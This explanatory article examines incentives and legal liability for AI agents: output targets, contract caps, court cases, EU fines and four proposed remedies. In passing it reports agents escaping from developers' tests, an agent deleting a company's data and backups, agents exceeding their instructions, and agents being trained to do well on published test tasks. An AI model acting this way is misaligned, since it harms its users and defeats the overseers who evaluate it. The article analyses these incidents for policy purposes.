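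Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what the three did. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the dismissals may discourage dissent even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid talking to outside evaluators at all. The three wrote that this was already happening.

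They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that hasn't happened. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would evaluate its models from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. It will be a better test of OpenAI's attitude than either side's statements, particularly if an evaluator finds something embarrassing just before a launch.

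### Output targets at the firms that use agents

Some employers have made using AI a condition of doing well at work, or of having a job. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that using AI was now a "baseline expectation". Shopify would ask about AI use in performance reviews, and teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. The software company described earlier, which ordered its programmers to double their output, set a target for merged changes.

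It is much harder to find a firm that has publicly set aside hours for reviewing agents' work, or that limits how many agents one person may run. China's old rule requiring one remote operator for every three robotaxis was similar, but it was set by a government and applied to cars. Shopify's hiring policy could make review harder to staff, since a team that needs another reviewer would have to argue that an AI reviewer wouldn't be good enough.

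An output target can encourage a programmer to supervise her agents less carefully. Suppose she has ten hours a week to review their changes. If she spends ten minutes on each change instead of 30, she merges 60 a week instead of 20, and her recorded output triples. Suppose also that the quicker review misses one extra error in every 20 changes, and each error takes five hours to fix. Fixing the three extra errors then takes the firm 15 hours for each week of her merges, but much of that work falls on colleagues, months later.

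The firm may still benefit. The quick reviews produce 40 more changes, so they are worthwhile if each extra change is worth more than 22.5 minutes of somebody's time. But the target rewards the reviewer for working quickly whether or not the firm benefits. She has no reason to find out how many errors escape, and her manager may not know either.

If a firm credits reviewers by the number of reviews they complete, people will approve more changes without reading them, and if it counts comments, they will write pointless ones. A firm could instead trace later errors to the changes that caused them and show each team the total cost. This would make the people who decide how much reviewing to do more aware of what poor review costs, but it would require records that few firms seem to keep.

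### What the contract leaves to the customer

Developers' terms generally make the customer responsible for checking output. Under OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, users should evaluate output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer decides where a person needs to review the output.

This is reasonable up to a point, since the customer knows what the work is for. But the terms also limit what the developer pays if the customer misses something. OpenAI's 2024 terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If a similar cap applies to OpenAI's Dots, a customer on the $20-a-month plan could recover at most $240. If the agent wrongly bought $1,000 of non-refundable flights, that customer would bear at least $760 of the loss, unless consumer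 law overrode the cap.

Large buyers can negotiate, and Sharma recommends that they ask for notice when promised protections change, a right to have problems fixed, and a way out of the contract. Developers have sometimes accepted more risk when customers cared enough. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output after many firms had hesitated to use AI for fear of being sued.

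Under the usual pricing, the customer also bears the cost of failure. A subscription costs the same however many tasks fail, and a developer that charges by the amount of text a model processes earns more when the agent has to try again. Suppose each attempt costs $4, half the results are usable, and a person whose time costs $100 an hour takes 12 minutes to check each result. A usable result then costs an average of $8 in fees and $40 in checking. Refunding failed attempts would save the customer only $4 of that $48.

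Some vendors charge for customer service agents by the conversation. Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved, with no charge for the rest. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at $2 for each conversation, whatever the outcome. If Agentforce resolved half of its conversations, a company would pay $4 for each one resolved.

### When an agent harms somebody else

People outside the contract have to rely on the courts, which have so far tended to consider first whether the company that used the AI is responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The passenger didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or prove that they had tested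 it badly.

Suppliers can face claims too. A federal judge in California has allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that rejected him. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to show which company was at fault.

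The European Union has updated its rules on defective products to cover software, including AI. The new directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but a company like PocketOS, which lost its customers' bookings, would not.

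In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer reported on 4 December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that it was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. If it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The liability rule would help, for example, a supplier that received 40 wrong orders from a customer's agent, but it might do nothing for the customer, who is not a third party.

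Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum for Anthropic would be about $2bn based on a full year at its third-quarter revenue, but the law uses the previous year's turnover, which is smaller for a fast-growing company. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that exemption could cover the tests from which the agents escaped. Any fines would not go to the victims.

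### Four remedies compared

In the invented example used earlier, another month of testing prevents $100m of harm, of which the developer would bear 30%, or $30m. A rival has raised the cost of delay to $60m, so the developer releases immediately. A remedy has to make up the $30m difference. The table gives the change needed under each remedy.

| Remedy | What it changes | When the developer would wait |
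|---|---|---|
| Liability | The share of the harm that the developer pays for | Its share rises from 30% to more than 60% |
| Outside evaluation of every firm before release | The business lost to rivals during testing | The cost of delay falls from $60m to under $30m |
| Published reliability figures | What buyers will pay for a better-tested agent | Buyers pay over $30m more for it |
| Payment only for accepted work | The revenue lost when the agent fails | On $1bn of work, testing raises the accepted share by more than three percentage points |

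**Liability** is the only one of the four that compensates people who never chose to use the agent, and it covers rare errors that no buyer would notice in a trial. A fine has a similar effect on the developer. If a month of testing made a $2bn fine 1.5 percentage points less likely, that month would be worth an extra $30m to the developer. The main objection is that a developer doesn't control how customers use its agent. PocketOS left a powerful access token in a file, and Railway deleted the backups along with the data, so making Anthropic or Cursor pay for everything would have given PocketOS and Railway less reason to be careful. Courts can divide the blame only if they have good records of what the agent did.

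**Outside evaluation** would let people other than the developer learn about an agent's faults, and if every developer had to wait for it, a careful one would lose less business to competitors. There is good reason not to rely on developers' own tests. Alan Chan, of the research group GovAI, told reporters that the tests developers publish may not represent how they actually use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The main objection to outside evaluation is that evaluators depend on the developer for access, and sometimes on employees who are willing to talk to them. Chan also described the AI tools that investigators used to read the records of misbehaving agents as "super, super unreliable". If evaluators can't read the records reliably, a mandatory evaluation could delay every agent without finding many faults.

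**Published reliability figures** would cost the least and interfere the least with what firms do. A buyer could compare how often two agents finish a task correctly, how often they exceed their instructions, and how much checking they need. But a buyer can't tell from one figure how well an agent would do their particular work. OpenAI's agents did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding, so a developer could publish almost any average by choosing the tasks. An independent body could choose the tasks in advance, but developers would then train their agents to do well on those tasks. Like reputation, published figures would do little about rare errors.

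**Payment only for accepted work** gives the developer a direct reason to reduce failures, and it doesn't require a new law. The main objection is that somebody has to define "accepted". Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, and some of those who leave will have given up. With office work, a buyer might reject good results to avoid paying, or accept bad ones that look right, in which case the developer would collect its fee for errors that supervision missed. A contract could hold back part of the fee for several months and deduct the cost of errors that surface, as builders' customers often do. Developers would probably charge more for this, and buyers could judge from the size of the increase how far the developer trusts its own agent.
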